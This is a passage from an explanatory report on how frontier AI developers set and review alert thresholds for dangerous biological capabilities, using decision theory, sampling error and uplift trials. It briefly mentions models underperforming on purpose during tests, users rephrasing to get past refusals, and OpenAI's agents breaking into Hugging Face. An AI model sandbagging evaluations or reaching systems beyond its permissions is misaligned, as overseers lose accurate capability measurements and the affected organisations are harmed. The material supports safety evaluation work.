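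However, the rule works only for companies behind the frontier, and how many points a model should trail by is subjective. A threshold tied to the models of 2024 also catches more new models each year, whether or not they are dangerous. METR accepts this because it meant the thresholds only to mark when tests that take few resources are no longer enough. It warns that the later stages of its template may not be adequate for companies at the frontier.

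### Leaving time before the next test

The leading developers can't promise to stay behind other developers, so they need a threshold that gives them enough warning to act. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) sets its alert threshold to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level "before the evaluations are run again".

Google DeepMind gives no formula, but the definition implies a calculation like this one:

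alert score = critical score − (monthly progress × months until the next test) − allowance for better elicitation

Suppose a model at the critical level would score 80 on some test, new models gain 4 points a month, and the company tests every three months. If it allows another 6 points for better elicitation, it should set the alert at 80 − 12 − 6 = 62. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the company must either lower the alert to 50 or test every six weeks to keep it at 62. Google DeepMind's framework allows both responses when progress is too fast for the safety buffer.

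This approach allows for the possibility that a model is safe when tested but later improves, which expert baselines don't account for. It suits a company that keeps training its models and can't repeat every test each week. However, progress may come in jumps, and one unusually good training run could use up the whole buffer. Google DeepMind also intends to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability, which partly addresses this risk.

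The first number in the formula is harder to set because nobody knows what a model at the critical level would score. The developer is therefore subtracting a cautious margin from a guess. Under METR's template, the developer commits to publishing, for each danger, both its best estimate of what a model with the dangerous capability would score and a lower score below which it is confident that a model lacks the capability. Anyone could then see how large the buffer is and argue about whether it is large enough.

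OpenAI's indicative thresholds differ slightly from Google DeepMind's alerts in that they concern what a model may already be able to do, rather than what it may become able to do before the next round of tests. OpenAI runs its automated tests before every release that its framework covers, so it has less need for a margin to cover the time between tests.

OpenAI needs a margin for weak elicitation because it treats every test result as a lower bound. In its 2025 framework, it promises to account for this uncertainty but doesn't specify how large the margin should be, except when a model seems to underperform on purpose. In that case, OpenAI may replace the measured result with a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored otherwise.

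OpenAI also wants its tests to have high precision, meaning that most alerts are correct, and high recall, meaning that the tests catch most dangerous models. Moving the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other, and the framework's main text doesn't specify how OpenAI balances them.

This wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the earlier framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was still applying that framework when it assessed Astra in August 2026, but the rewrite that Constantin reported later that month may change how the indicative thresholds work.

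### Limiting how often the system answers

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, chose a different kind of number. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated in December of that year, made release depend on how the finished system responds to dangerous questions. With SecureBio, xAI had written an internal collection of biology and chemistry queries, some harmless and some restricted. Its criterion for release was that the system answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

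The restricted queries concern steps where xAI thinks an attacker would need help, such as planning an attack or getting around controls on the sale of materials. The company trains its models to decline such requests and adds filters that check conversations for these topics and block the reply.

The answer rate therefore measures refusal and reveals little about what the model knows. A model that knew nothing about virology would still fail the test if it tried to answer the questions. If xAI doubled Grok's knowledge of virology and left the refusals and filters alone, the answer rate could stay the same.

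This number is still useful for a company that doesn't release its model's weights. The public can use the model only through the company's service, so the harm depends on the answers people can get from that service. A knowledge test on a version without refusals can't measure that. The number is also easy to understand and applies to the system people will use.

The answer rate works better as a check on safeguards than as a trigger for adding them. OpenAI instead starts by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, uses the result to decide whether the model needs strong safeguards, and then tests those safeguards. A company that looks only at the answer rate may not notice that its model has become much more dangerous until someone gets past the refusals.

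One in 20 is also less strict than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who tried 14 phrasings of a question would have about an even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, though. A system might refuse 19 questions every time and always answer the twentieth. Repetition wouldn't help the user then, and the danger would depend on which question the system answered.

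xAI didn't state how many restricted queries it used, which affects how much a pass is worth. A system that answered 4 out of 100 would meet the criterion, but its true answer rate could plausibly be as high as 10 percent. Nor did xAI set a minimum for answering the harmless queries, so a system that refused everything would pass.

The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that xAI's thresholds are "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. That seems right about the model's capability, but it is too harsh on the idea of an answer rate, which would be informative if xAI had published the number of queries and included determined attempts to get around the refusals.

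The December 2025 framework listed three knowledge tests (VCT, WMDP and BioLP-Bench) but set no threshold for any of them. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other tests later, but its next framework had fewer numbers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June 2026, no longer gives the 1-in-20 figure or names the three biology tests in its sections on CBRN weapons and on which risks the company accepts. The company now compares each risk with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin, and makes the final decision as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

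### Starting from an acceptable amount of harm

xAI's newer approach resembles the way engineers regulate dams or nuclear plants, where someone first decides how much risk is tolerable and then derives the technical limits from it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed this for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Their argument is that a limit on harm is easier to justify than a limit on ability, since harm is what people want to prevent.

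The calculation can be quite short. If *N* groups a year attempt an attack, a model raises each group's chance of success by *p*, and a successful attack kills *H* people, then the model adds *N* × *p* × *H* expected deaths a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that society would accept one expected death a year from a model, that five groups try each year and that a successful attack kills 2,000 people. The largest acceptable increase in the chance of success is then:

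*p* = 1 / (5 × 2,000) = 0.0001

That is one hundredth of a percentage point, far too small for any experiment with human volunteers to detect. The acceptable increase also depends heavily on the guess about how many groups will try. It is ten times larger with one attempt every two years, and ten times smaller with 50 attempts a year.

The developer would then have to convert the increase into a test score, which would require knowing how much each extra point on, say, VCT adds to an attacker's chance of success. No developer knows this. Koessler and her co-authors accept that risk estimates are unreliable. They recommend using a limit on harm to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on those thresholds.

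Even if the final number is unreliable, the exercise forces a developer to write down its assumptions. Critics can then object that five attempts a year is too low, for example, which is easier than arguing with an unexplained threshold of 60 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, gives credit to developers that commit to a defined method of breaking each route to disaster into separate, measurable steps. It also looks for a commitment to revise this analysis when testers discover a new route.

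Developers have so far adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI sets its threshold for severity at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law on frontier AI, which xAI cited in its 2025 framework, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. These figures only define which events count as disasters. A developer would also need to decide how likely it will allow such an event to become, and neither OpenAI's framework nor xAI's gives a number for that. Google's 2026 definition of its critical level mentions "expected harm", also without a figure.

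### Which numbers are public

| Organisation | Basis for the number | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab (2025) | Expert scores, with some assumed values | Yellow lines of 41.3%, 55% and 51.3% | Red lines for biology and chemistry |
| METR (template) | Well below experts and earlier models | Reference scores | The thresholds, which each developer fills in |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Warning before the next round of tests | Definition of an alert threshold | The scores and the size of the buffer |
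| OpenAI (April 2025) | Performance suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold | Definition of an indicative threshold; expert scores for some tests | The indicative thresholds |
| xAI (December 2025) | How often the system answers restricted queries | Fewer than 1 in 20 | The queries and how many there are |
| xAI (June 2026) | Acceptable risk with a safety margin | A description of the process | Any figure for acceptable risk |

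The two largest developers in the table explain in their frameworks what an alert threshold is, but don't give the scores. OpenAI publishes expert scores next to its models' results, such as the 42 percent on ProtocolQA, but doesn't confirm in the main text of its framework that these are the thresholds. Anthropic was more open when it published numerical criteria for Claude Opus 4.

Keeping weapons information secret is a good reason to withhold test questions but a poor reason to withhold the threshold score. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a company becomes concerned at 60 percent on a test that no outsider has seen. A company might reasonably worry that a public threshold would be awkward to change if the test turned out to be faulty, or that its staff would be tempted to aim for a score just below it.

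Nobody outside a company can check a threshold that the company keeps secret. OpenAI's definition requires it to set its indicative thresholds in advance. But if a model scored 62 percent and OpenAI announced that the score hadn't triggered an alert, outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold had always been 65 percent or had been 60 percent a week earlier.

METR's template deals with this by having a committee approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect. The developer publishes the new number on the day it adopts it and keeps the old versions online. Every three to six months, it also consults an outside auditor about its scores and its forecast of when its models will reach the thresholds. A company that wants to keep its numbers private could still give them to the auditor before testing begins.

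## How is an alert threshold balanced between false alarms and misses?

The aim that OpenAI sets for its tests, "high precision and high recall", can be put into numbers, because both terms are fractions. If a dangerous model is one that has crossed the capability threshold, then:

precision = alerts for dangerous models / all alerts

recall = alerts for dangerous models / all dangerous models

Suppose a developer screens 100 models, six of which are dangerous, and gets 20 alerts, five of them for dangerous models. Precision is 5/20, or 25 percent, because the other 15 alerts were false alarms. Recall is 5/6, or 83 percent, because the screen missed one dangerous model.

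It's easy to get high precision or high recall alone. An alert threshold of zero flags all 100 models, which makes recall perfect but cuts precision to 6 percent. A threshold that only the most dangerous model reaches gives perfect precision but recall of only 17 percent. A developer that wants to improve both needs a better test. With its current test, it must decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss. Decision theory gives a simple way to work that out.

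### What each mistake costs

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given its score and whatever else the developer knows about it. Let C_F be the cost of a needless review and C_M the cost of a miss. If the developer reviews the model, its expected loss from a mistake is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If it skips the review, its expected loss is *p* × C_M. Reviewing is the better choice when the second loss is larger, which happens when:

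*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, the developer should review only models that are more likely dangerous than not. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should review any model with more than a 1 in 101 chance (about 1 percent) of being dangerous. Almost all of its reviews could then be false alarms even if the policy is right. Kaur (2026) also uses decision theory to determine how strong the evidence from a safety test needs to be in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

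The ratio of 100 is illustrative, but plausible assumptions give a similar figure. Suppose a review costs $1 million, including the delay, and a missed model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected cost of the miss is $100 million, or 100 times the cost of the review. Nobody has measured that added chance, and the cutoff depends on it. If it is only 1 in 10,000, the ratio drops to 10 and the developer should review models with more than about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous.

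The balance also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer pays for the review and loses sales while the release waits, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would set its threshold higher than the public would want. Competition makes this worse, since a delay costs the company more when a rival is about to release a similar model. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) identifies two main reasons why testing may fail to give warning: competition between developers and uncertainty about how fast capabilities will improve.

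A miss can also affect later models, because developers may rely on the mistaken clearance when they assess them. Under OpenAI's framework, models that the company fine-tunes or distils (trains to imitate a larger model) from a cleared model ordinarily need no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have increased significantly. Other developers may clear a new model because it scores lower than an older one that was "deemed safe".

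### A score is only an estimate

The cost rule applies to a probability, but the developer has a test score, and part of that score is luck. A test contains a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different result. If a model's true accuracy is *a* and the test has *n* independent questions, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is:

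standard error = √(*a* × (1 − *a*) / *n*)

Suppose models become dangerous at a true accuracy of 50 percent and the test has 300 questions. The standard error of a model's score is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points. If the developer also sets the alert at 50 percent, the alert will miss about half of the models whose true accuracy is exactly 50 percent, because they will score slightly lower by chance.

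The developer can reduce misses by lowering the alert threshold to 45 percent. A model on the danger line now has to score more than 1.73 standard errors below its true accuracy to avoid an alert, which happens about 4 percent of the time. But a harmless model with a true accuracy of 42 percent now triggers a false alarm about 15 percent of the time, up from about 0.25 percent.

| Questions | Alert set at | Chance of missing a model at 50% | Chance of flagging a harmless model at 42% |
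|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |
| 300 | 45% | 4% | 15% |
| 1,200 | 47.5% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 107 | 41.6% | 4% | 53% |

The last two rows show the effect of test length. With four times as many questions, the standard error halves, so the developer needs a margin of only 2.5 points and almost never flags the harmless model. With 107 questions, the number in the text-only version of VCT, the margin grows to more than 8 points, and the harmless model is more likely than not to trigger an alert. These results assume that the questions are independent. If several questions concern the same technique, a model will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the true standard error will be larger.

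A developer comparing a new model with an older one can reduce the error on the difference between their scores without writing more questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing models item by item, because noise that affects both cancels out. If two models each have a standard error of 2.9 points on separate sets of questions, the error on the difference is about 4.1 points. If both answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the error falls to about 2.6 points. This helps with thresholds like METR's, which depend on the scores of reference models, but the developer needs the older model's answer to each question, not just its published total.

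Sampling error is a bigger problem when reviewers are looking for something rare, such as a harmful answer that only occasionally gets past a model's refusals. Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean result will happen by luck about 59 percent of the time, and if the rate is half that, 77 percent of the time. The clean result does little to show which rate is right. When harmful answers are as common as 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false clean result below 5 percent. Kaur says current evidence can't exclude the possibility that some kinds of weapons risk are in the rare range, but doesn't claim that any are.

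### Leaving room for progress

A margin for luck protects against misjudging the model's current ability. Google's 2025 definition of an alert threshold calls for a margin for progress between tests, which is added to the margin for luck. If models gain three points between rounds of the 300-question test, the alert threshold drops again, from 45 to 42 percent.

The harmless model with a true accuracy of 42 percent now triggers an alert half the time, compared with 0.25 percent of the time when the developer allowed no margins. An allowance for better elicitation would raise that rate further. Some of these false alarms are useful, since a model at 47 percent isn't dangerous yet but may be by the next test.

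The model in Bova and colleagues' paper shows another reason to leave room. They imagine a set of tests arranged by how much danger each can reveal, and estimate a model's danger from the most severe test it passes. Tests above the model's true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, and the model has gone a distance *d* past the danger line, the chance of having detected the crossing is:

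1 − e^(−*kd*)

Here *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. When the model crosses the line, *d* is zero and so is the chance of detection, which rises only as the model moves further past the line. With an illustrative *k* of 0.5, the chance is 39 percent after one unit of progress and 63 percent after two.

The developer can make up for this lag by setting the alert below the danger line. To have a 95 percent chance of an alert by the time the AI crosses that line, it would need to set the alert six units lower, or three if it doubled the sensitivity of its tests in that range. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump can't go unnoticed for long. Their model doesn't include false alarms, so it shows only the benefits of lowering the alert and can't determine how low it should be.

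### Why most alerts can be wrong

The number of false alarms also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a developer screens 200 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its screen catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 30 percent of the others. Human reviewers then examine every flagged checkpoint and reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not it is dangerous. All of these numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages:

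| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints screened | 10 | 190 |
| Flagged by the screen | 9.5 | 57 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 8.55 | 5.7 |
| Cleared at either stage | 1.45 | 184.3 |

The screen raises 66.5 alerts, of which only 9.5, or about 14 percent, are for dangerous checkpoints. Its recall is excellent, but harmless checkpoints outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so even a moderate false alarm rate produces many more false alerts than true ones.

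The same screen would have a precision of less than 2 percent if only one of the 200 checkpoints were dangerous, and 76 percent if half of them were. A developer therefore can't promise high precision based on its test alone. Precision should improve as models get closer to the danger line, even if the test stays the same, because a larger share of the checkpoints will be dangerous.

Human review clears 51.3 of the 57 harmless checkpoints that the screen flagged, which raises the share of positive findings that are correct from 14 to 60 percent. Reviewers never see the dangerous checkpoints that the screen missed, 0.5 on average, and they wrongly clear an average of 0.95 dangerous checkpoints that it flagged. Together, the two stages miss 1.45 of the 10 dangerous checkpoints, so the overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent. Better reviewers could not raise it above the screen's recall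 of 95 percent.

Each extra stage at which a developer can clear a model adds another chance to miss a dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a possible sequence of three assessments: a comparison with earlier models, tests of specific bottlenecks and a simulation of large parts of an attack. If each stage caught 95 percent of the dangerous models that reached it, the full sequence would catch 86 percent. The first stages can clear the most models, but they are also the cheapest and least realistic.

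Reviewers can miss fewer dangerous models by also confirming doubtful cases, as they do when they make a precautionary determination. Suppose they confirm 99 percent of the dangerous checkpoints they see but also wrongly confirm 30 percent of the harmless ones. The two stages together then miss only 6 percent of dangerous checkpoints, but 17 harmless ones get safeguards instead of about six.

### When the screen stays quiet

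In this example, an alert raises the chance that a checkpoint is dangerous from 5 percent to 14 percent, which is far from proof. The absence of an alert lowers it to 0.5 / 133.5, or about 0.4 percent. That is below the 1 percent cutoff, so a developer for which a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless review is right not to review these checkpoints. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad, the cutoff would be 0.1 percent, and the developer would have to review all 200 checkpoints, so the screen would save no work.

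Recall alone can't show whether the absence of an alert is good evidence that a model is safe. Kaur illustrates this with two hypothetical red-teaming campaigns that both succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models. The first also succeeds against 10 percent of safe models, and the second against 85 percent. A single failure of the first campaign is better evidence of safety than five failures of the second. Similarly, a biology test so easy that nearly every model triggers an alert has high recall, but an alert from it is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous.

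Under the cost rule, a flagged checkpoint can need a second review even after reviewers clear it. In this example, such a checkpoint still has a 1.8 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1 percent cutoff. A second review would be worthwhile if the new team used different methods, but it would add much less if both teams relied on the same weak prompts, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

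If only a high score can trigger a review, reviewers will never examine a dangerous model that scores low, so developers need other reasons to start a review. OpenAI's framework permits reviews of low-scoring models but doesn't require them, although the company plans periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests.

In the example, reviewing a random tenth of the 133.5 unflagged checkpoints would take about 13 reviews and find a dangerous one roughly once in every 22 rounds of 200 checkpoints. It makes more sense to review those where a miss is more likely, such as those just below the alert threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says that many developers may also set in advance an increase in performance, or a period of time, after which they run fuller tests however far the model seems from danger. With a performance trigger, a model that had improved abruptly would get a review even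 if its score on the biology questions was unremarkable.

### The cost of restricting a harmless model

In the two-stage example, reviewers wrongly confirm 5.7 harmless checkpoints. Each of these errors wastes a review and also leads the developer to add safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. A virologist developing a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as someone planning an attack, so a model that refuses to answer is less useful to both. OpenAI acknowledges that the biological capabilities it tracks can also help with "unlocking discoveries and cures". If a model could make a treatment available a year sooner, restricting it needlessly could also lead to deaths, though nobody would be able to identify the victims.

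In its 2025 framework, Google counted the "costs to innovation" of strict security as a reason not to require more of it for models with certain hacking abilities, because such models might also help defenders. Google also allowed for changing its recommended security levels if the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweighed the risks.

The cost rule can account for this if the developer uses separate cutoffs for review and safeguards. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless review but only 10 times as bad as needless safeguards. The developer should then start a review at a probability of about 1 percent and add safeguards at about 9 percent. In the example, a flagged checkpoint has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, so the developer should add temporary safeguards during the review. Once reviewers clear the checkpoint, the chance falls to 1.8 percent and the developer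 should lift the safeguards. If a miss were only three times as bad as needless safeguards, the safeguard cutoff would be 25 percent, and the developer should wait for the review before restricting anything.

An alert by itself doesn't stop a virologist from using the model, unless it delays the release. Harm to legitimate research is therefore a better argument for careful review and narrow safeguards than for a higher alert threshold. OpenAI's advisory group tries to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and giving trusted users fuller access is one way to do that.

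How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on how the model is released. If a company offers a model only through its own service, it can limit the damage from either mistake by loosening needless restrictions or tightening weak ones later. It can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to set a lower alert threshold for open models than for closed models with the same scores.

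Once a company has built safeguards for one dangerous model, it can treat the next as dangerous with little extra work, so it has less reason to spend months finding out whether that model is actually dangerous. OpenAI, for example, expects to reuse many of its safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones. Researchers who use the new model face the restrictions whether or not it is dangerous.

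### One alarming test or all of them?

Most developers run several tests, so they also need a rule for combining the results. They can start a review when a model crosses the alert threshold on any test, when it crosses on all of them, or at some number in between. Suppose a developer has three tests, each of which catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If the tests make their errors independently, the choice of rule has a large effect:

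| Rule for starting a review | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 80% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| At least two of the three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

Acting on any single alert is the cautious choice. Under METR's template, a model avoids a fuller evaluation only if it stays below the threshold on every test. The method in Bova and colleagues' model is also cautious, because it uses the most severe danger that any test reveals. Requiring all three alerts would miss nearly half of the dangerous models. Combining tests can improve both precision and recall, as the two-out-of-three rule does compared with a single test.

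Combining real tests helps less than the table suggests, because their errors aren't independent. A tester who fails to get a model's best performance on one set of biology questions will probably fail on the others too. If all three tests always made the same mistakes, every row of the table would match the first.

The right rule also depends on what the tests measure. If three tests measure the same skill in different ways, one high score may be a better guide than two low ones caused by refusals. If each test covers a separate step an attacker must complete, help with one step may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule for the second case, in which a model that gets past all the identifiable bottlenecks in a scenario may receive precautionary safeguards or further tests.

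Anterola and colleagues give the mathematics behind both cases. When an attack has several necessary stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If three stages have chances of 50, 50 and 2 percent, the total is 0.5 percent. A model that raised the first two to 100 percent would increase the total only to 2 percent, because nearly everyone would still fail at the hardest stage. This is a fair argument for requiring alerts on every stage.

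Some stages of an attack can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker has two independent routes through a stage, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one will work is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent. Anterola and colleagues warn that calculations that ignore alternative routes make an attack look harder than it is. A developer that tests only one route, and requires a high score on it to trigger a review, could miss a model that helps with the other.

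They add that automated laboratories and design software are making some physical and practical stages easier. A rule that requires an alert at every stage is safe only as long as the stages without an alert still stop attackers. For a first screen, where a false alarm leads only to a review, the any-one-test rule or a two-out-of-three rule seems more sensible. Requiring evidence on every stage is more reasonable later, when the developer is deciding on restrictions that affect all its users.

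### No known cases to learn from

Developers cannot replace the error rates in these examples with measured ones. A doctor can check a new blood test against patients known to have the disease, but developers have no collection of models confirmed to enable novices to make a weapon. Even a small collection would leave a screen's recall uncertain. If the screen caught ten out of ten dangerous models, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 74 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that recall was at least 95 percent, a developer would need to test the screen on 59 known cases with no misses.

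False alarms are only slightly easier to measure. A developer can run the screen on old, weak models that almost certainly aren't dangerous, but those are the easiest to clear. Models that fall just short of dangerous are harder to clear, and nobody knows which models those are.

Real attacks provide no answer either. Anterola and colleagues write that there have been so few sophisticated biological attacks in modern times that a risk model "cannot be back-tested against outcomes that do not exist". They contrast this with hacking, where researchers can compare their estimates with reports of actual break-ins. The biological model's numbers are structured expert opinions, which more interviews can refine but not confirm.

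Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested how well experts can turn scores into risk estimates, using hacking as the subject. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from a public test that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the chance that criminals using the model would succeed in creating malware. Their starting point was professional forecasters' estimate of a 25 percent chance without a model.

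The experts' estimates rose to 30–35 percent for the models of the time and to 40–65 percent for a model that could solve the whole test. To set an alert threshold, a developer could choose the largest increase in attackers' success it was willing to accept and read the matching score off a curve like this. However, Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed widely. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating. A longer study could fix some of these problems, but in biology, experts would still have to make the same kind of estimate without records of real attacks to guide them.

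Anterola and colleagues suggest a way to use such estimates without hiding the disagreement. Experts would give a range for how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine thousands of draws from those ranges. A threshold would trip if the overall increase in the chance of success exceeded some level, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the results, so a 10 percent chance of a doubling would be enough. By the cost rule, that cutoff is right for someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Anterola and colleagues call this method a target because nobody has yet collected the estimates for the stages that matter most.

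The other way to check a screen is to compare its results with those of a more realistic and expensive study. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using simulated attacks to find out which scores on cheaper tests correspond to real help. Amazon has used its own study this way, and trials in which novices do laboratory work are more realistic still. If models that score below 45 percent on the screen never help people in the expensive study, the developer has some reason to trust an alert threshold of 45 percent.

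Expensive studies have sampling errors, as screens do, so a developer shouldn't trust them too much. Anterola and colleagues note that in Anthropic's trials with experts, the measured uplift rose from 1.82 times with one model to 1.97 times with a later one, just short of a threshold of 2. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so noise could explain the increase, and it could also explain why the later model stayed below the threshold. The screen and the study can also agree and both be too low, if the same team gets a poor performance out of the model in each.

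## Who reviews a model after an alert, and what do they examine?

After an alert, the developer's own staff usually review the model, and senior executives decide what to do about the findings. The reviewers can ask specialists to question the model, have novices work with it, or commission laboratory studies. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of its procedure, which covers a review from start to finish.

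### One review at OpenAI

Suppose a model that OpenAI is preparing for release scores above the indicative threshold on a biology test. Staff enter this result and the model's other scores in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI notes that Anthropic uses similar reports.

The report goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The Preparedness Framework mentions clearing a model only when its scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, so it isn't clear whether the group may clear one after an alert without a deep dive. The group is probably allowed to, because it judges all the evidence together, including how sound the tests were, but a deep dive would be the obvious way to settle any doubt.

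At this stage, the kind of help the model gives matters more than its score. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers and gives examples of each. A model in the lowest tier may diagnose common experimental failures and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The middle tier has the same definition as the High threshold. A model in that tier gives help similar to a conversation with a specialist. This help leads to successful troubleshooting, and a non-specialist would struggle to find it online or in manuals.

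To tell these tiers apart, reviewers need evidence of uplift, which a set of questions can't provide.

If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers how someone could cause severe harm with the model, how well each safeguard works and how much risk would remain. OpenAI can start building the safeguards before the formal finding if the model seems likely to cross the threshold. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or rejects them and suggests better ones or different release conditions. It also considers whether other developers already offer equally capable models and how well those developers safeguard them.

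### Who has the last word

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed.

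The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and can review decisions, which the board can reverse. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release, so this check works only if the committee notices a problem and acts on it. OpenAI also keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework.

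Some of OpenAI's review arrangements may be changing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. OpenAI also plans to rewrite its framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds it first outlined in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described separate controls for research, internal use and public release, so a review just before release is only one of several checks.

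Anthropic, Google and Amazon have also left the decision to their own executives. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, before releasing the model. Google's framework of February 2025 had internal councils review and approve the response plan after an alert. Under the framework Amazon published that month, senior leaders reviewed the planned safeguards and decided whether to release the model. Later editions may assign these roles differently.

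One clear advantage of Anthropic's arrangement was that outsiders knew which two people were responsible. A council may bring in more points of view, but it is harder to hold to account. No outside expert could block a release at any of the four companies.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Expert red-teaming is usually the quickest way to follow up an alert. In 2025, Amazon had three specialists score its Nova Premier model on 120 biology prompts, and concluded that it had some emerging capability but was below the threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists this evaluation among ten earlier studies of CBRN uplift.

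Red-teaming proves more when it elicits dangerous help from a model than when it fails to. A model that gives dangerous help 2 percent of the time would still have about a 9 percent chance of giving none in 120 prompts (0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.09).

Red-teaming also lacks a comparison group. A specialist who gets an excellent answer can't tell whether a novice would have known to ask the question or would have found the same answer with a search engine.

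A controlled uplift trial tests whether a model helps novices by comparing those who have it with those who have only the internet. It takes many more people than red-teaming, and small trials are often inconclusive. In a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, 15 small teams planned biological attacks on paper. The study found no significant difference between teams with and without a model, but with so few teams, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

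Trials can also take so long that their results are out of date when published. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and published its findings the following year. Hong and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2025 in a laboratory trial published in 2026. To get results before release, a developer has to run the trial on an unreleased model and wait for it to finish.

Laboratory studies come closest to measuring the ability described in the thresholds because participants do practical work, though on harmless tasks that require similar skills. Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices and found no significant uplift on their main measure, but the model helped modestly with intermediate steps. Earlier laboratory studies had only eight or ten participants. With five people in each group, one person's success changes the group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

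Outside evaluators can use any of these methods, and the main reason to bring them in is to check the developer's own findings. They don't always get the time they need to understand the company's systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators two days on site, then extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they described as considerably less reliable than that of human researchers. The incident did not involve weapons, but someone reviewing months of biology tests in six days would have a similar problem.

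### Amazon's trial with novices

After its small evaluation of Nova Premier, Amazon ran one of the largest uplift trials so far and published it in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and the trial ended with 527 usable "red teams", each apparently a single person. The participants planned attacks on paper, with or without help from an unnamed frontier model that was then unreleased.

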